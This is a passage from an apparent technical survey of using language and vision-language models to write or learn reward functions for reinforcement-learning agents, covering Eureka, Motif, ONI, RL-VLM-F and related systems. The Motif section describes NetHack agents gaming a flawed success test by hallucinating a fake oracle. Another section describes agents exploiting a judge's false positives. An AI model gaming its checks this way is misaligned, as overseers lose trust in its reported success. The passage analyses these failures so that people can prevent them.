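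If the aim is to test whether the model can write a reward, the prompt should leave out any existing reward for the task. Ma and colleagues remove it from the source code, and Xie and colleagues remove it from the pool of examples. The copied numbers in Lift Cube and Pick Cube show that rewards for closely related tasks can also reveal much of the answer. Someone who just wants a working reward has no reason to leave out a good existing one. In either case, the prompt should omit variables that will be unavailable where the reward will run.

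### What a test run cannot catch

A test run shows whether the code returns a number, but not whether it rewards the intended behavior. If the model wrote `p[1]` instead of `p[2]` in line 3, the function would reward moving the cube sideways, and no error would appear.

It is just as easy to confuse local and global coordinates. In DoorKey, `agent_pos` gives the agent's position on the whole grid, but the observation is a 7×7 patch with its own coordinates. Suppose the agent stands at (6, 5) and faces the goal at (6, 6). In the patch, the goal appears at (3, 5). Code that subtracts one pair from the other gets a distance of 3 squares, although the goal is right in front of the agent.

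One published reward, which GPT-4 wrote for the Lift Cube task without an example, compares the height of the cube's centre with the target height but omits the cube's half-width. The reward is therefore highest when the centre is at 0.20 metres, but the expert's code counts success only from 0.22 metres. Xie and colleagues attribute the weaker results of rewards written without an example to their lack of clear stages, but this error may also have contributed.

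Ma and colleagues show a reward for turning an object in a robot hand, to which the language model had added a penalty on angular velocity. The penalty applies only at speeds above 0.5, but it shrinks as the object spins faster, from 0.61 at a speed of 0.6 to 0.007 at 1.5, before weighting. If the penalty was meant to discourage fast spinning, it should grow with speed instead.

One way to find some of these errors is to compute the reward for pairs of states where one is obviously better. Comparing a cube at 0.20 metres with one at 0.22 would have exposed the Lift Cube mistake in seconds, without training an agent. But somebody has to think of the right pair, and an agent in training will visit many states that nobody thought to compare.

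## Searching for better reward code by training on it

Training an agent on a reward tests it far more thoroughly than having a person check it on a list of states, because training pushes the agent toward whatever behavior earns the most reward. Eureka (Ma et al., 2023) therefore uses training to improve the rewards it generates. A language model writes a batch of candidate rewards, and the system trains a policy on each one and measures its task score. The system then prompts the model to write improved versions of the best candidate, given a record of its training.

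### Eureka's loop

The first prompt contains a sentence describing the task, the part of the environment's source code that computes observations, and general advice on format. GPT-4 independently generates 16 reward functions from this prompt. Some crash, but rarely all 16. If each had a 50% chance of crashing, that would happen about once in 65,000 batches. In every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, at least one function in the first batch ran.

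Eureka trains an agent once with PPO on each candidate reward that executes. In the next round, GPT-4 writes 16 revisions of the candidate with the highest task score. After five rounds, Eureka returns the best reward from any round. Eureka repeats this search five times per task, since a single search can settle early on a poor idea and then only refine it. That makes 80 candidates per search and 400 per task, or up to 11,600 training runs for the paper's 29 tasks. One search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 GPUs, because the simulator, Isaac Gym, also runs on the GPUs and can make learning up to 1,000 times faster.

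In each round, Eureka's prompt includes only the latest reward and its training record, so GPT-4 may repeat an idea that failed two rounds earlier. Eureka also continues from the best candidate of the latest round, even if an earlier round produced a better one. Several later systems change one of these rules.

Training results vary by chance, and each candidate is scored on a single run, so the best candidate in a batch may have scored highest by chance. Ma and colleagues trained policies on the final reward five times and reported the average, which removes much of this random variation from the published scores.

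### Reward reflection

A task score shows how well a policy did but doesn't show which part of the reward to change. Eureka therefore also gives GPT-4 a text summary that Ma and colleagues call reward reflection. It lists the value of every reward component at regular points in training, along with the task score and episode length. By the prompt's rules of thumb, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole reward if success stays near zero, and rescale, rewrite or drop any component that barely changes. If one component is much larger than the others, GPT-4 should rescale it to a proper range.

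In one of the paper's examples, a simulated five-fingered hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. When the object reaches the target, a new target appears, and the task score counts successes in a row. GPT-4's first reward had one component, exp(−20 × d), where d measures the mismatch between the object's orientation and the target. Training produced this record, shortened here:

| Quantity | First reading | Second reading | Last reading | Highest |
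|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation reward | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Successes in a row | 0.00 | 0.83 | 8.83 | 9.29 |
| Episode length | 7 | 384 | 434 | 482 |

The rotation reward barely moved after the second reading, while the successes rose tenfold. By the rules of thumb, a flat component is a sign of trouble. Here it's partly a result of the task, because each success brings a new target and the mismatch starts again. GPT-4 judged the component mostly adequate and kept it. It noted that episode lengths varied and suggested a penalty on large angular velocities to steady the spinning. The revised reward was

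exp(−20 × d) − exp(−10 × (v − 5)),

where v is the angular speed and the second term applies only when v exceeds 5. The task score rose from 9.29 to 10.43.

The new penalty shrinks as the object spins faster, the same flaw as in the other hand-rotation reward. Since each score came from one training run, some of the gain may be luck. The search can still make progress when GPT-4's reasoning is wrong, because it selects rewards by their measured results.

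In a second example, where a humanoid robot should run fast, GPT-4 makes better use of the record. The reward for speed v was exp(v) and had climbed above 200, while the reward for an upright posture stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 divided the speed by 5 before taking the exponential, which cuts the speed reward from 148 to 2.7 at a speed of 5. It also weakened the posture reward and added a penalty on effort. The score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

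Ma and colleagues tested the contribution of the component histories by removing them from the feedback, leaving only the task score. The average normalised score on the nine Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%, with larger losses on robots that have many joints.

### What Eureka achieved in 2023

The 29 tasks covered ten kinds of robot. Nine tasks came from Isaac Gym, and 20 came from a benchmark in which two robot hands pass objects, open doors or unscrew bottles. For comparisons between tasks, the paper uses a normalised score:

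(score − sparse score) / |human score − sparse score|.

The sparse score comes from training directly on the task score, and the human score comes from training on the benchmark's expert-written reward. An automated reward that does as well as the expert's gets 1.

According to the abstract, Eureka outperformed the experts on 83% of tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% appears to include ties. In the results section, Eureka matched or exceeded the human level on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks, which is 24 of 29, or 83%. For the 52% figure, Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging, so that a few huge gains could not dominate. Language to Rewards, the template method, performed comparably to Eureka only on simple tasks such as balancing a pole. With GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4, Eureka did worse but still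 matched or exceeded the human level on most Isaac Gym tasks.

Revising rewards worked better than sampling more first attempts. On both benchmarks, the best reward after two rounds of 16 candidates was better than the best from a single round of 32. The comparison did not go beyond 32 candidates, so it doesn't show whether the same holds for 80.

Starting from an expert's reward helped on every task where the researchers tried it. On a task where the hands have to pour from a kettle into a bucket, the expert's reward led to success 11% of the time, and one round of revision raised this to 91%. Ma and colleagues suggest that people generally know which variables matter but are worse at turning them into a reward. The rewards Eureka wrote from scratch often had little in common with the experts'. On the hand-rotation task, one scored 1.45 times the human level even though its values were negatively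 correlated with those of the expert's reward.

The best-known demonstration is a simulated hand that spins a pen. A policy trained directly on spinning did not complete a single cycle, so the researchers used a curriculum, which starts with an easier task. The policy first learned to turn the pen to random orientations, then trained with the same reward on the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. It could then spin the pen for many cycles in a row.

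Some goals, such as running naturally, are hard to express as a task score, so a person can write the feedback instead. Ma and colleagues did this for the humanoid, with one candidate per round and comments in everyday language. They then showed 20 students videos of the resulting policy and the best policy from the automatic search. A large majority preferred the one trained with human feedback, which ran a little slower but more steadily. The study compares only two policies, so it shows that comments can improve one gait but gives little evidence of how reliably they do so.

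### What later systems change

Most successors keep the cycle of writing, training and revising, and replace one part of it. To help with transfer to real robots, *DrEureka* (2024) has the language model choose how to randomise the simulator's physics as well as write the reward, and its tests include a four-legged robot walking on a yoga ball. CARD, from *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024), checks candidate rewards against preferences between recorded trajectories, which avoids a training run in every round. *REvolve* (2024) maintains a population of rewards and ranks them by people's preferences instead of a programmed task score. *R\** (2025) evolves the reward's structure and tunes its parameters separately. *LaRes* stores the experience collected under different rewards in a shared buffer so that training can reuse it. Mo has the language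 model write several versions of each reward component and refines the components whose versions differ most, assuming that disagreement signals ambiguity. *R²E* (2026) assigns different roles to parallel calls of the language model so that the candidates in a batch are less alike.

Three other changes, to the training budget, the search history and the unit of revision, come with enough detail to judge.

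### Dividing a fixed training budget

Eureka gives every candidate reward whose code runs the same amount of training, even if the candidate is plainly failing halfway through. *ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice of which candidate to train as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines while paying for each pull. ORSO picks a candidate, trains that candidate's own policy for a hundredth of a normal run, measures the task score and picks again. A budget of 15 full runs therefore allows 1,500 turns.

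Unlike a slot machine, whose odds stay fixed, a policy improves as it trains, so a candidate that looks poor after ten turns may be the best after a hundred. The selection rule therefore has to keep training some doubtful candidates without using the whole budget on them. The rule that worked best adds up how far each candidate has fallen short of the best achievable score, and stops training a weak candidate once its total matches the leader's. The proof that this rule works well assumes that one candidate's accumulated score stays ahead of the others' throughout.

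Zhang and colleagues tested ORSO on six Isaac Gym tasks, with 4, 8 or 16 candidate reward functions and training budgets of 5, 10 or 15 full runs. At the largest budget, ORSO's task score was 56% higher than when training was split equally among the candidates. They estimated that an equal split needed up to eight GPUs to reach the human level as fast as ORSO did on one. Even simple rules, such as testing every candidate briefly and then committing to the best one, did much better than an equal split.

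They also tried 96 candidates on a task where a four-legged robot has to run. Dividing 15 full runs equally would have given each candidate only about 16% of a normal run. The best rule still found an effective reward, but the rewards found by the greedier rules did not, on average, beat the human-written one. In the main experiments, eight candidates with as large a budget as possible gave the best results.

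ORSO depends on early scores to distinguish between candidates. If the task score is all-or-nothing, as in DoorKey, every candidate may score zero for its first hundred turns, leaving the selection rule no basis for preferring one.

### Searching a tree of rewards

Eureka's prompt drops most of the search history. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, keep all of it in a tree. Each node stores a reward function, the idea behind it in words, its task score and its training record, and each revision becomes a child of the reward it revises. To choose what to revise next, RF-Agent starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value of

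Q + λ (√(2 log(N_parent + 1) / N_child) + v).

Q reflects the task scores in that child's branch, rescaled from 0 to 1. N counts visits, so the square root is large for branches the search has rarely visited. The last term, v, is the language model's own rating of how likely the reward is to produce an expert-level policy. It helps early in the search, when nearly every candidate may score zero. The factor λ shrinks over time, which shifts the search from exploring to improving the best branches.

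The language model then receives one of five instructions: change the reward's components, change only the weights, borrow components from high-scoring rewards elsewhere in the tree, reason about the path of revisions that led to this node, or write a reward unlike the existing ones. On a task where two hands turn a cup, the first revision on one successful path added a reward for the distance to the handles. A later revision borrowed from other branches and added a reward for steady rotation, and another added one for steady movement.

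Gao and colleagues gave Eureka, RF-Agent and an automated version of *REvolve* 80 candidates each on seven Isaac Gym tasks. These are the average normalised scores:

| Language model | Eureka | REvolve, automated | RF-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 | 0.67 | 1.70 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.03 | 2.68 |

Changing the language model helped Eureka more than changing the search did. With GPT-4o, Eureka also scored higher than RF-Agent with the weaker model.

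About four fifths of RF-Agent's lead over Eureka with GPT-4o comes from one task, in which a robot arm opens a cabinet drawer. Agents trained on the expert's reward succeed there 11% of the time, and those trained on the sparse reward 4%, so every seven percentage points of success add a whole point to the normalised score. RF-Agent's lead on the other six tasks is modest, with an average score of 1.34 to Eureka's 1.19.

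RF-Agent did better on harder two-handed tasks, where each method had 512 candidates and GPT-4o-mini wrote the code. On three tasks where the expert's reward works well, such as stacking blocks, RF-Agent roughly matched the human level, while Eureka and REvolve reached less than half of it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the tree does not reduce the number of training runs.

### Reusing parts of a reward

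When Eureka's language model rewrites a whole function, it can lose a component that worked. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, store components separately. Their system keeps a pool of named modules, each with a description and a short piece of code, and builds each reward as a weighted sum:

R(s, a) = w₁m₁(s, a) + w₂m₂(s, a) + … + w_K m_K(s, a).

In each round, the language model may add, delete, modify or rewrite modules. It produces three versions in parallel, and the system trains a policy on each. The system discards versions that score too far below the best so far and adds the modules of the others to a common pool. If every version falls short, the system gives the language model feedback on what failed and returns to the previous pool, a rollback that Eureka lacks.

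The weights combine the language model's estimate of each module's importance with the correlation, during training, between the module's reward and the task score, allowing for delayed effects. This correlation can be misleading. For example, as an agent learns to run, its speed and energy use both rise, so a module that rewards energy use would look helpful.

Liu and colleagues compared the three systems on 17 tasks, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the language model and about 80 training runs per system. They report that MLREF beat the best rival by 25.2% on the seven Isaac Gym tasks and by 6.6% on ten two-handed tasks. The cabinet drawer again has a large effect. The second and last rows of this table follow from the paper's results for each task:

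| Measure | Eureka | RF-Agent | MLREF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average normalised score, seven Isaac Gym tasks | 2.14 | 2.63 | 3.29 |
| The same without the cabinet task | 1.64 | 1.49 | 1.56 |
| Average success rate, ten two-handed tasks | 66.4% | 65.1% | 70.8% |
| Number of tasks with the best average result | 8 | 3 | 6 |

Eureka, the oldest of the three, had the best result on more tasks than either of the others, and the best average when the cabinet task is excluded. MLREF's clearest gains were on a few tasks where the others did poorly, such as the cabinet task, stacking blocks and lifting a pot with two hands.

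MLREF progressed more steadily than Eureka from round to round. On a task where two hands throw and catch an object, Eureka's scores fell sharply after a strong first round. But Eureka returns the best reward from any round, and its final reward for this task still had a higher success rate than MLREF's (72% against 64%). Steady progress matters more if the search may have to stop early or if each round builds on the last.

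Liu and colleagues also removed parts of MLREF on three tasks. Without the pool, MLREF kept 73% of its performance on average, and without reflection it kept 53%. With GPT-4o in place of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MLREF kept 41%. Together with the GPT-4o-mini results, this suggests upgrading the language model before building a more elaborate search.

### Search, repair or a single generation

Search is useful because candidate rewards vary so much in quality. Cardenoso and Caarls found that the average candidate fails and that good results require several independent runs. Suppose one reward in ten would train a successful policy. A batch of 16 then contains at least one good reward 81% of the time, and a batch of 80 almost always does. But testing each candidate requires a training run, and 80 runs in sequence take about 13 hours if each lasts ten minutes, or almost three months if each lasts a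 day.

When simulation takes little compute and a program can measure success, search is the best choice. Eureka's simple loop is a sensible place to start, since the evidence that newer methods beat it depends heavily on a few tasks. A good existing reward should go into the first round, as the kettle example shows. Before anyone uses the winning reward, they should train several new policies with it, because its score in the search came from a single run.

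When simulation is slow, a designer can learn more from each training run by writing many candidate reward functions, rejecting the bad ones with recorded trajectories as CARD does, and dividing the available training among the remaining eight or so as ORSO does. After that, repairing the best candidate is usually a better use of time than training another full batch, because each repair attempt takes one training run while a round of Eureka takes up to 16. However, a repair requires diagnosing what went wrong, and the history of the reward components may not be enough for that.

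If no simulator exists, the designer can still generate several rewards and check whether each ranks recorded successes above failures. Only one or two can be tried on the real machine, where a bad reward wastes hours of operation and may damage hardware. A reward template reduces the risk by giving the language model fewer ways to make mistakes. For a robot that will be used for years, building a simulator and transferring the policy from it, as in *DrEureka*, may be cheaper than learning on the hardware.

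When simulation takes little compute but nobody can write the task score, people can compare videos of the trained policies, but this takes their time in every round. Cardenoso and Caarls instead have language models derive the score from the task description. This makes the search fully automatic, but if the models misunderstand the task, the reward and the score may share the same mistake, and the search will then select for it.

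## Training a reward model on the foundation model's judgements

Reward code needs variables that a program can read. No simulator variable records whether a negotiator was stubborn, and it is hard to write a formula for how neatly a cloth is folded. A foundation model can often judge such things from a text description or an image, and the simplest way to use it is to query it whenever the agent needs a reward.

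### One question per episode

In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3 to judge whether each episode met the user's objective, and converted its yes or no into a reward of 1 or 0. The user can state the objective as a phrase or show it through a few labelled examples.

In one task, an agent bargains with a partner over books, hats and balls, and the user wants it to negotiate in a certain style, such as stubborn or competitive. With three examples and short explanations in the prompt, GPT-3 labelled 90% of the negotiations correctly. A classifier trained on the same three examples labelled 50% correctly and needed hundreds more examples to match GPT-3. Agents trained on GPT-3's labels negotiated in the right style 80% of the time, compared with 84% for agents trained on the true definition of each style. In a pilot study, ten users gave agents trained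 for their chosen style an average rating of 3.7 out of 5, and agents trained for the opposite style 1.6.

Even these small experiments ran into query limits. In a game where the agent accepts or rejects a proposed split of money, Kwon and colleagues asked GPT-3 to judge 50 proposals, saved the answers and reused them as rewards for 10,000 training steps. This works only if the same situations recur.

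Larger environments need far more answers from the language model. In *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) trained agents for two billion steps on NetHack, a dungeon game with hundreds of kinds of monster. Training took about 20 hours, during which a small Llama model on one GPU labelled about 810,000 of the game's text messages. At that rate, labelling every step separately would take more than five years. Asking the model once per episode would need fewer calls, but the reward would be sparse, and winning NetHack takes tens of thousands of steps or more.

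### Motif asks its questions before training

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) completed all their queries to the language model before training the agent. NetHack displays a short message on 10% to 20% of its screens, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!", and they used these messages as captions for the observations. They recorded games by agents at different stages of training and drew 500,000 pairs of observations from them. For each pair, they prompted Llama 2 70B to summarise its knowledge of NetHack, analyse the two messages and state which was better, or that neither was.

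The second stage fits the reward model, a network that reads a message and returns a number r. The network's rewards imply a probability that the first observation, o₁, is better than the second, o₂:

P(o₁ ≻ o₂) = exp(r(o₁)) / (exp(r(o₁)) + exp(r(o₂)))

If the language model chose o₁, the loss for that pair is −log P(o₁ ≻ o₂), and training adjusts the network to minimize the average loss. Most preference-based systems in this field use this pairwise preference loss.

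Suppose the network gives 0.5 to "The door opens." and −0.5 to "It's solid stone." The difference is 1, so P is 0.73. If the language model chose the door, the loss is 0.31, and training widens the gap (at a difference of 2, the loss is 0.13). If it chose the stone, the loss is 1.31, and training narrows the gap and then reverses it. If its answer was "neither", the loss is the average of the losses for the two choices, which is lowest when the rewards are equal.

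Adding 10 to every reward would not change the loss, so the network's zero point is arbitrary. The difference between two messages' rewards reflects how consistently the language model chose one over the other. If it always chooses a message that is only slightly better, that message can therefore get a much larger reward, even if it hardly matters to the game.

Motif adjusts the rewards before the agent trains on them. It rescales them to a standard range, sets those below the median to zero and divides the rest by the cube of the number of times the message has appeared in the episode. The second appearance of a message therefore earns an eighth of the first reward, and even endless repetition adds only about 20% to that first reward. When the researchers removed this division, agents got stuck in loops. The language model had favoured interacting with weapons and armour, which is sound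 NetHack strategy, but the agents had no action for using them.

In the last stage, an agent trains with PPO on the adjusted reward, or on the sum of that reward and the game's own. The agent makes no further calls to the language model.

### What the NetHack agents learned

Agents trained only on Motif's reward reached higher game scores than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on the sum of the two did better still. Two other tasks give a reward only when the agent reaches the third or fourth level of the dungeon. Agents trained only on that sparse reward never succeeded, while Motif's agents made substantial progress. Klissarov and colleagues attribute this partly to rewards that come early. The message for opening a door ranks among the best because opening a door tends to lead to progress. The reward therefore works somewhat like a potential, but it isn't guaranteed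 to leave the best policy unchanged.

The comparison favours Motif in one respect, because the recorded games came from agents trained for up to a billion steps on the game score. Motif therefore already depended on a usable dense reward. But it did not need expert play. The results fell only slightly when the researchers discarded all pairs involving high-scoring episodes and kept about 100,000 pairs.

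The prompt also influences what the agent learns. The standard prompt mentions killing monsters, collecting gold and going downstairs, and agents scored lower without this hint. Compared with the prompt without the hint, one favouring gold led agents to collect 106% more gold, one favouring combat led to 150% more kills, and one favouring descent had a smaller effect of 17%. MaestroMotif, a later system, uses this kind of feedback to train separate skills.

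Small changes to the prompt's wording can also change what the agent learns. In the oracle task, the agent gets a reward for finding a character who lives deep in the dungeon. With the standard prompt and both rewards combined, agents completed the task in about 30% of episodes, although no earlier method had made real progress without human demonstrations. But these agents almost never left the first level. They had learned to kill a yellow mold and eat its corpse, which makes the player hallucinate, and then to stay near a monster without attacking until it looked like the oracle. This counted as a success because the task's test checks what a nearby character looks like to the player. With a reworded prompt that meant nearly the same thing, the agents went down the dungeon to look for the real oracle.

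The loophole was in the environment's own test, but agents trained on that test alone never found it because they did not survive the thousands of turns it takes to meet the right monster. With Motif's reward added, agents learned to survive that long, and the test then rewarded them for the trick. Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, since each reward produced acceptable behaviour when used alone. When they ran a version that a hallucinating agent could not pass, Motif's agents still sometimes succeeded, but less often, so the 30% overstates their ability to find the oracle.

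### Labelling while the agent trains

Zheng and colleagues remove the need for recorded games. In their system, ONI, the agent sends new messages to a language model on another machine and continues to train while it waits for labels. The newest messages go to the front of the queue. The agent runs at 80% to 95% of its normal speed, and the language model labels at most 0.04% of the observations. ONI has three variants:

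| Variant | Question to the language model | Reward for a message without a label | Range of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Is this message helpful? | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| Classification | Is this message helpful? | A trained classifier's guess | 0 or 1 |
| Ranking | Which of these two messages is better? | A reward model's estimate | Continuous |

The classification variant matched Motif on every task except the oracle task, where it still did well, and it needed neither the recorded games nor the score-trained agents that produced them. Retrieval, which is only a lookup table, did almost as well. It works because useful messages such as "You find a hidden passage." recur often. Ranking, which uses Motif's loss, did not significantly outperform classification. The researchers suspect this is because their tasks take place early in the game, where the agent sees few distinct messages.

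When the researchers kept only one label in a hundred, retrieval's performance fell sharply while classification's hardly changed. Using four labelling GPUs instead of one made no clear difference to any variant. A low-compute version of ELLM, which compares words without regard to their order, nearly matched ONI on the main tasks, but it trained almost identical agents for "collect gold but do not kill monsters" and for the opposite goal.

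Retrieval is a good method to try first in an environment with a limited set of messages, because a person can read the whole table and correct bad entries. ONI also queues new messages for labelling when the agent reaches unfamiliar parts of the environment during training, whereas Motif's reward model has to extrapolate from the recorded games.

### Matching an image to a sentence

Most environments do not describe themselves in text, but nearly all can produce an image. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP, which converts an image and a sentence into vectors of the same length that point in similar directions when the two match. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the image vector v and the sentence vector g:

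R = (g · v) / (‖g‖ ‖v‖)

A simulated humanoid trained with sentences such as "a humanoid robot kneeling" learned five of eight poses, including kneeling, the splits and the lotus position, with a 100% success rate. It held its hands on its hips in 64% of episodes and never managed to cross its arms or stand on one leg. One author watched the agents and counted an episode as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of it.

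These results depended on how the scene looked. In the simulator's standard colours and camera view, the agent trained to kneel succeeded in 36% of episodes. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle raised it to 100%. CLIP was trained on ordinary pictures, which probably also explains its failure on MiniGrid's coloured shapes.

Model size mattered even more. Of four CLIP models, only the largest produced an agent that could kneel, and the other three led to no successes. Yet the agreement between CLIP's rewards and human labels on a fixed set of images improved smoothly with size, so a designer could not have told from this measure alone which model would work in training.

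Rocamonde and colleagues also encode a neutral description, "a humanoid robot", and draw a line from its vector to the goal's vector. Moving the image vector part of the way towards this line reduces the influence of features unrelated to kneeling, such as the background. This brought the rewards closer to human labels, especially for the smaller models.

A single image is enough to recognise a pose, but not to recognise walking or to tell whether an object is slipping or held firmly. RoboCLIP instead compares a video of the whole attempt with a sentence. *MVR* (2026) points out that the agent then receives its reward only at the end, so the reward is sparse again.

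### Comparing two images

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun et al., 2024) applies Motif's kind of comparison to images and repeats it throughout training. At intervals, the system draws pairs of images from the agent's recent experience and gives them to a vision-language model with a one-sentence goal. The model first describes how well each image meets the goal, then, in response to a second prompt, chooses the first image, the second or neither. The system discards the pairs for which it chose neither, updates the reward model with the preference loss and recalculates the rewards of all stored experience.

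The researchers tested RL-VLM-F on seven simulated tasks, including opening a drawer, folding a cloth and moving a glass of water without spilling it. It did better on all seven than rewards from CLIP or from a similar model, BLIP-2, which solved only the easiest task, balancing a pole. On six of the seven, it did at least as well as a version of the method that took its preferences from the benchmark's own reward function.

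It also beat a version in which the vision-language model scored each image from 0 to 1. On the drawer task, the reward model trained on these scores returned zero throughout a successful attempt, probably because most of its training scores were zero. Comparing two images still gives information when both are far from the goal.

When comparing images, the vision-language model was right more often than wrong on every task, but its accuracy fell as the images became more alike. Agents close to success produce many similar images, so the labels are likely to be least accurate where precision matters most. The learned rewards were noisy even along a perfect attempt. On a task where the robot sweeps a cube into a hole, the highest reward did not come at the point of most progress, although the agents still learned the task.

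The setup was also easier than a real robot's. On the robot-arm tasks, Wang, Sun and colleagues made the arm invisible in the images so that it would not distract the vision-language model. The policies received the simulator's state variables, so only the reward relied on images. *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024) adapts the method to a fixed collection of recordings. It labels pairs from the collection, fits the reward model and trains a policy without any new attempts.

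### Estimating progress through a video

A model that could estimate how much of a task is complete at each moment would provide a dense reward without comparisons. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) found in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* that when a vision-language model is given the frames of a video in order and estimates a completion percentage for each, the percentages rise steadily whatever the robot does. The model can produce this pattern from the order of the frames alone, without using their content.

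Generative Value Learning shuffles a video's frames but keeps the first one in place, because many videos would look just as plausible backwards. The model then estimates the percentage of the task completed by each of the other frames. Its earlier answers remain in the context, which helps keep the estimates consistent. The prompt, which *ROVER* (2025) reproduces, also allows negative percentages for frames that look worse than the start.

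Ma, Hejna and colleagues test the estimates without training a policy. They measure how well the estimates recover the true order of the frames in videos of competent robots. For example, if five frames, put back in order, have estimates of 0, 20, 60, 40 and 100, only the third and fourth are the wrong way round, and the rank correlation is 0.9. Most correlations were clearly positive on 1,000 videos from 50 robot datasets, with no training on robot data.

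A model that saw the frames in order and counted upwards would score a perfect 1 on this measure, so a high score is meaningful only if the frames were shuffled. The measure also gives little information about failed attempts, which make up most of what a learning agent produces. The applications in the paper all use recorded data, for example to filter out poor demonstrations or give more weight to good actions, so they do not test what happens when an agent explores in search of high estimates.

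Since 2025, researchers have trained vision-language models specifically to reward robots. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* describes several. ReWiND learns from a limited set of demonstrations and then rewards a robot for new tasks given in words. Large Reward Models produce several kinds of feedback, including estimates of progress and completion. The review describes Dopamine-Reward, which learns from videos taken from several angles, as the most mature of the 2026 models.

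Estimating progress is hard for any model when an agent drops an object and picks it up again, because the estimate should fall and then recover. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) introduces a benchmark for such cases.

### When a failure earns a high reward

*RoboReward* (2026) documents mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for reasoning about robots. In one video, the robot was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel. The model gave the video 5 out of 5, although it ends with the toy held above the towel. In another, the robot opened a drawer as instructed, but the model gave it 2 out of 5.

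A false positive, the first kind of mistake, is usually more dangerous because the agent can learn to repeat it. If holding the toy above the towel earns as much reward as putting it down, the agent has no reason to let go. It will probably discover the holding position first, since it comes earlier in the task, and may never explore further. A false negative mostly slows learning, unless real successes regularly earn less reward than some failure.

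Random mistakes do less harm than systematic ones. If a model accepts 95% of successes and a random 5% of failures, success still earns 19 times as much reward as failure on average, so the best policy does not change. Early learning is slower, though. If the agent succeeds in 1% of its attempts at first, about 84% of the rewarded ones are failures, and it needs many more attempts to learn that success earns more. But if the accepted failures are all attempts that end with a toy held above a towel, more training makes the behaviour worse.

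One remedy is to train the reward model on more failures. Robot datasets consist largely of successful demonstrations, so *RoboReward* creates failures from them by pairing a video with an instruction it does not fulfil, or by cutting the video off before the robot has finished. A cut just before the gripper opens would produce the case of the toy and the towel.

Another approach is to collect new labels as the agent learns, as ONI and RL-VLM-F do. If the agent finds a state that the reward model overrates, images of that state soon appear among the pairs that the foundation model compares. This corrects the reward model's errors but not those of the foundation model that labels its data. Correcting the foundation model's errors requires another source of information. *Preference VLM* (2025) adds a capped number of human labels, and FuRL, another system in the 2026 review, adjusts the vision-language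 model's rewards using the agent's own experience of the task.

A third approach limits how much reward the agent can get from a false positive. Dopamine-Reward feeds its progress estimates to the agent through policy-invariant reward shaping. Suppose a model wrongly rates a state at 0.9 and the agent stays there for 100 steps, with γ = 0.99. The agent collects a discounted total of about 57 if the rating is used as the reward, but the rating adds nothing over the whole episode if it is used as a potential. Shaping protects only against errors in the progress estimates. The agent still needs a signal for whether the task succeeded, and if that also comes from a vision-language model, the model's false positives count in full. The same risk arises when such a model serves as the labelling function of a reward machine.

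### What the designer gives up

None of these methods requires the reward to have access to the environment's variables, so they can work from a game's messages or a camera on a real robot. However, nobody can read the resulting reward line by line, and the designer has to trust it in states that the foundation model never judged, which for ONI is nearly all of them.

Some inspection is still possible. Klissarov and colleagues listed the messages with the highest and lowest rewards and noticed that Llama 2 tended to favour longer ones. With images, the nearest equivalent is to score recorded near misses before training, such as the toy above the towel, then watch the episodes with the highest rewards at intervals during training. Rocamonde and colleagues recommend independent monitoring of any agent trained on such rewards.

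A stronger foundation model will misread fewer images, but it still cannot judge what an image doesn't show. If the image doesn't show whether the gripper is touching the toy, a contact sensor and one line of reward code will work better than any vision-language model. When a few state variables are available, it therefore makes sense to use code to reward the events that decide success, and the learned reward to guide the agent towards them.

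## Having the model propose subgoals

A designer can also guide an agent by rewarding it for an event on the way to the goal, as the DoorKey reward did for picking up the key. A system that uses a language model to choose these subgoals has to propose one that makes sense in the current situation, detect when the agent has reached it, and use it in training, either by rewarding the agent or by giving the subgoal to the policy as an input. Language models are fairly good at proposing subgoals, but many of the failures come from detecting when the agent has reached them.

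### Asking for goals at every step

ELLM, the goal-phrase system built by Du and colleagues, does all three with text. It is meant for pretraining, a phase in which the agent explores before it has a task. A captioner lists what the agent can see and what it carries. The prompt adds the verbs the agent can use and two worked examples, and Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, answers with goals such as "chop tree". A second captioner describes the agent's latest action. If the system has suggested k goals, the reward is

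r = s if s > T, and 0 otherwise,

where s is the largest of the k cosine similarities between the caption's vector and the goals' vectors, and T is the threshold. Suppose T is 0.5 and the agent has just felled a tree. If the caption has a similarity of 0.8 to "chop tree" and 0.2 to "drink water", the agent gets 0.8. If the best match were 0.4, it would get nothing.

ELLM also drops any goal that the agent has already achieved in that episode. Without this filter, agents repeated a few easy goals. Zheng and colleagues found a similar problem in NetHack, where their simplified ELLM never succeeded on any of three tasks unless they reduced the reward for repeated messages.

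The main test was Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, with 22 achievements that build on one another. Du and colleagues made exploration harder by replacing the game's all-purpose "do" action with verb-noun combinations. This gave the agent 260 actions, many of them absurd, such as drinking a furnace. ELLM's agents unlocked about six achievements per episode, compared with fewer than three for agents rewarded only for novelty and nine for agents with a perfect list of sensible goals.

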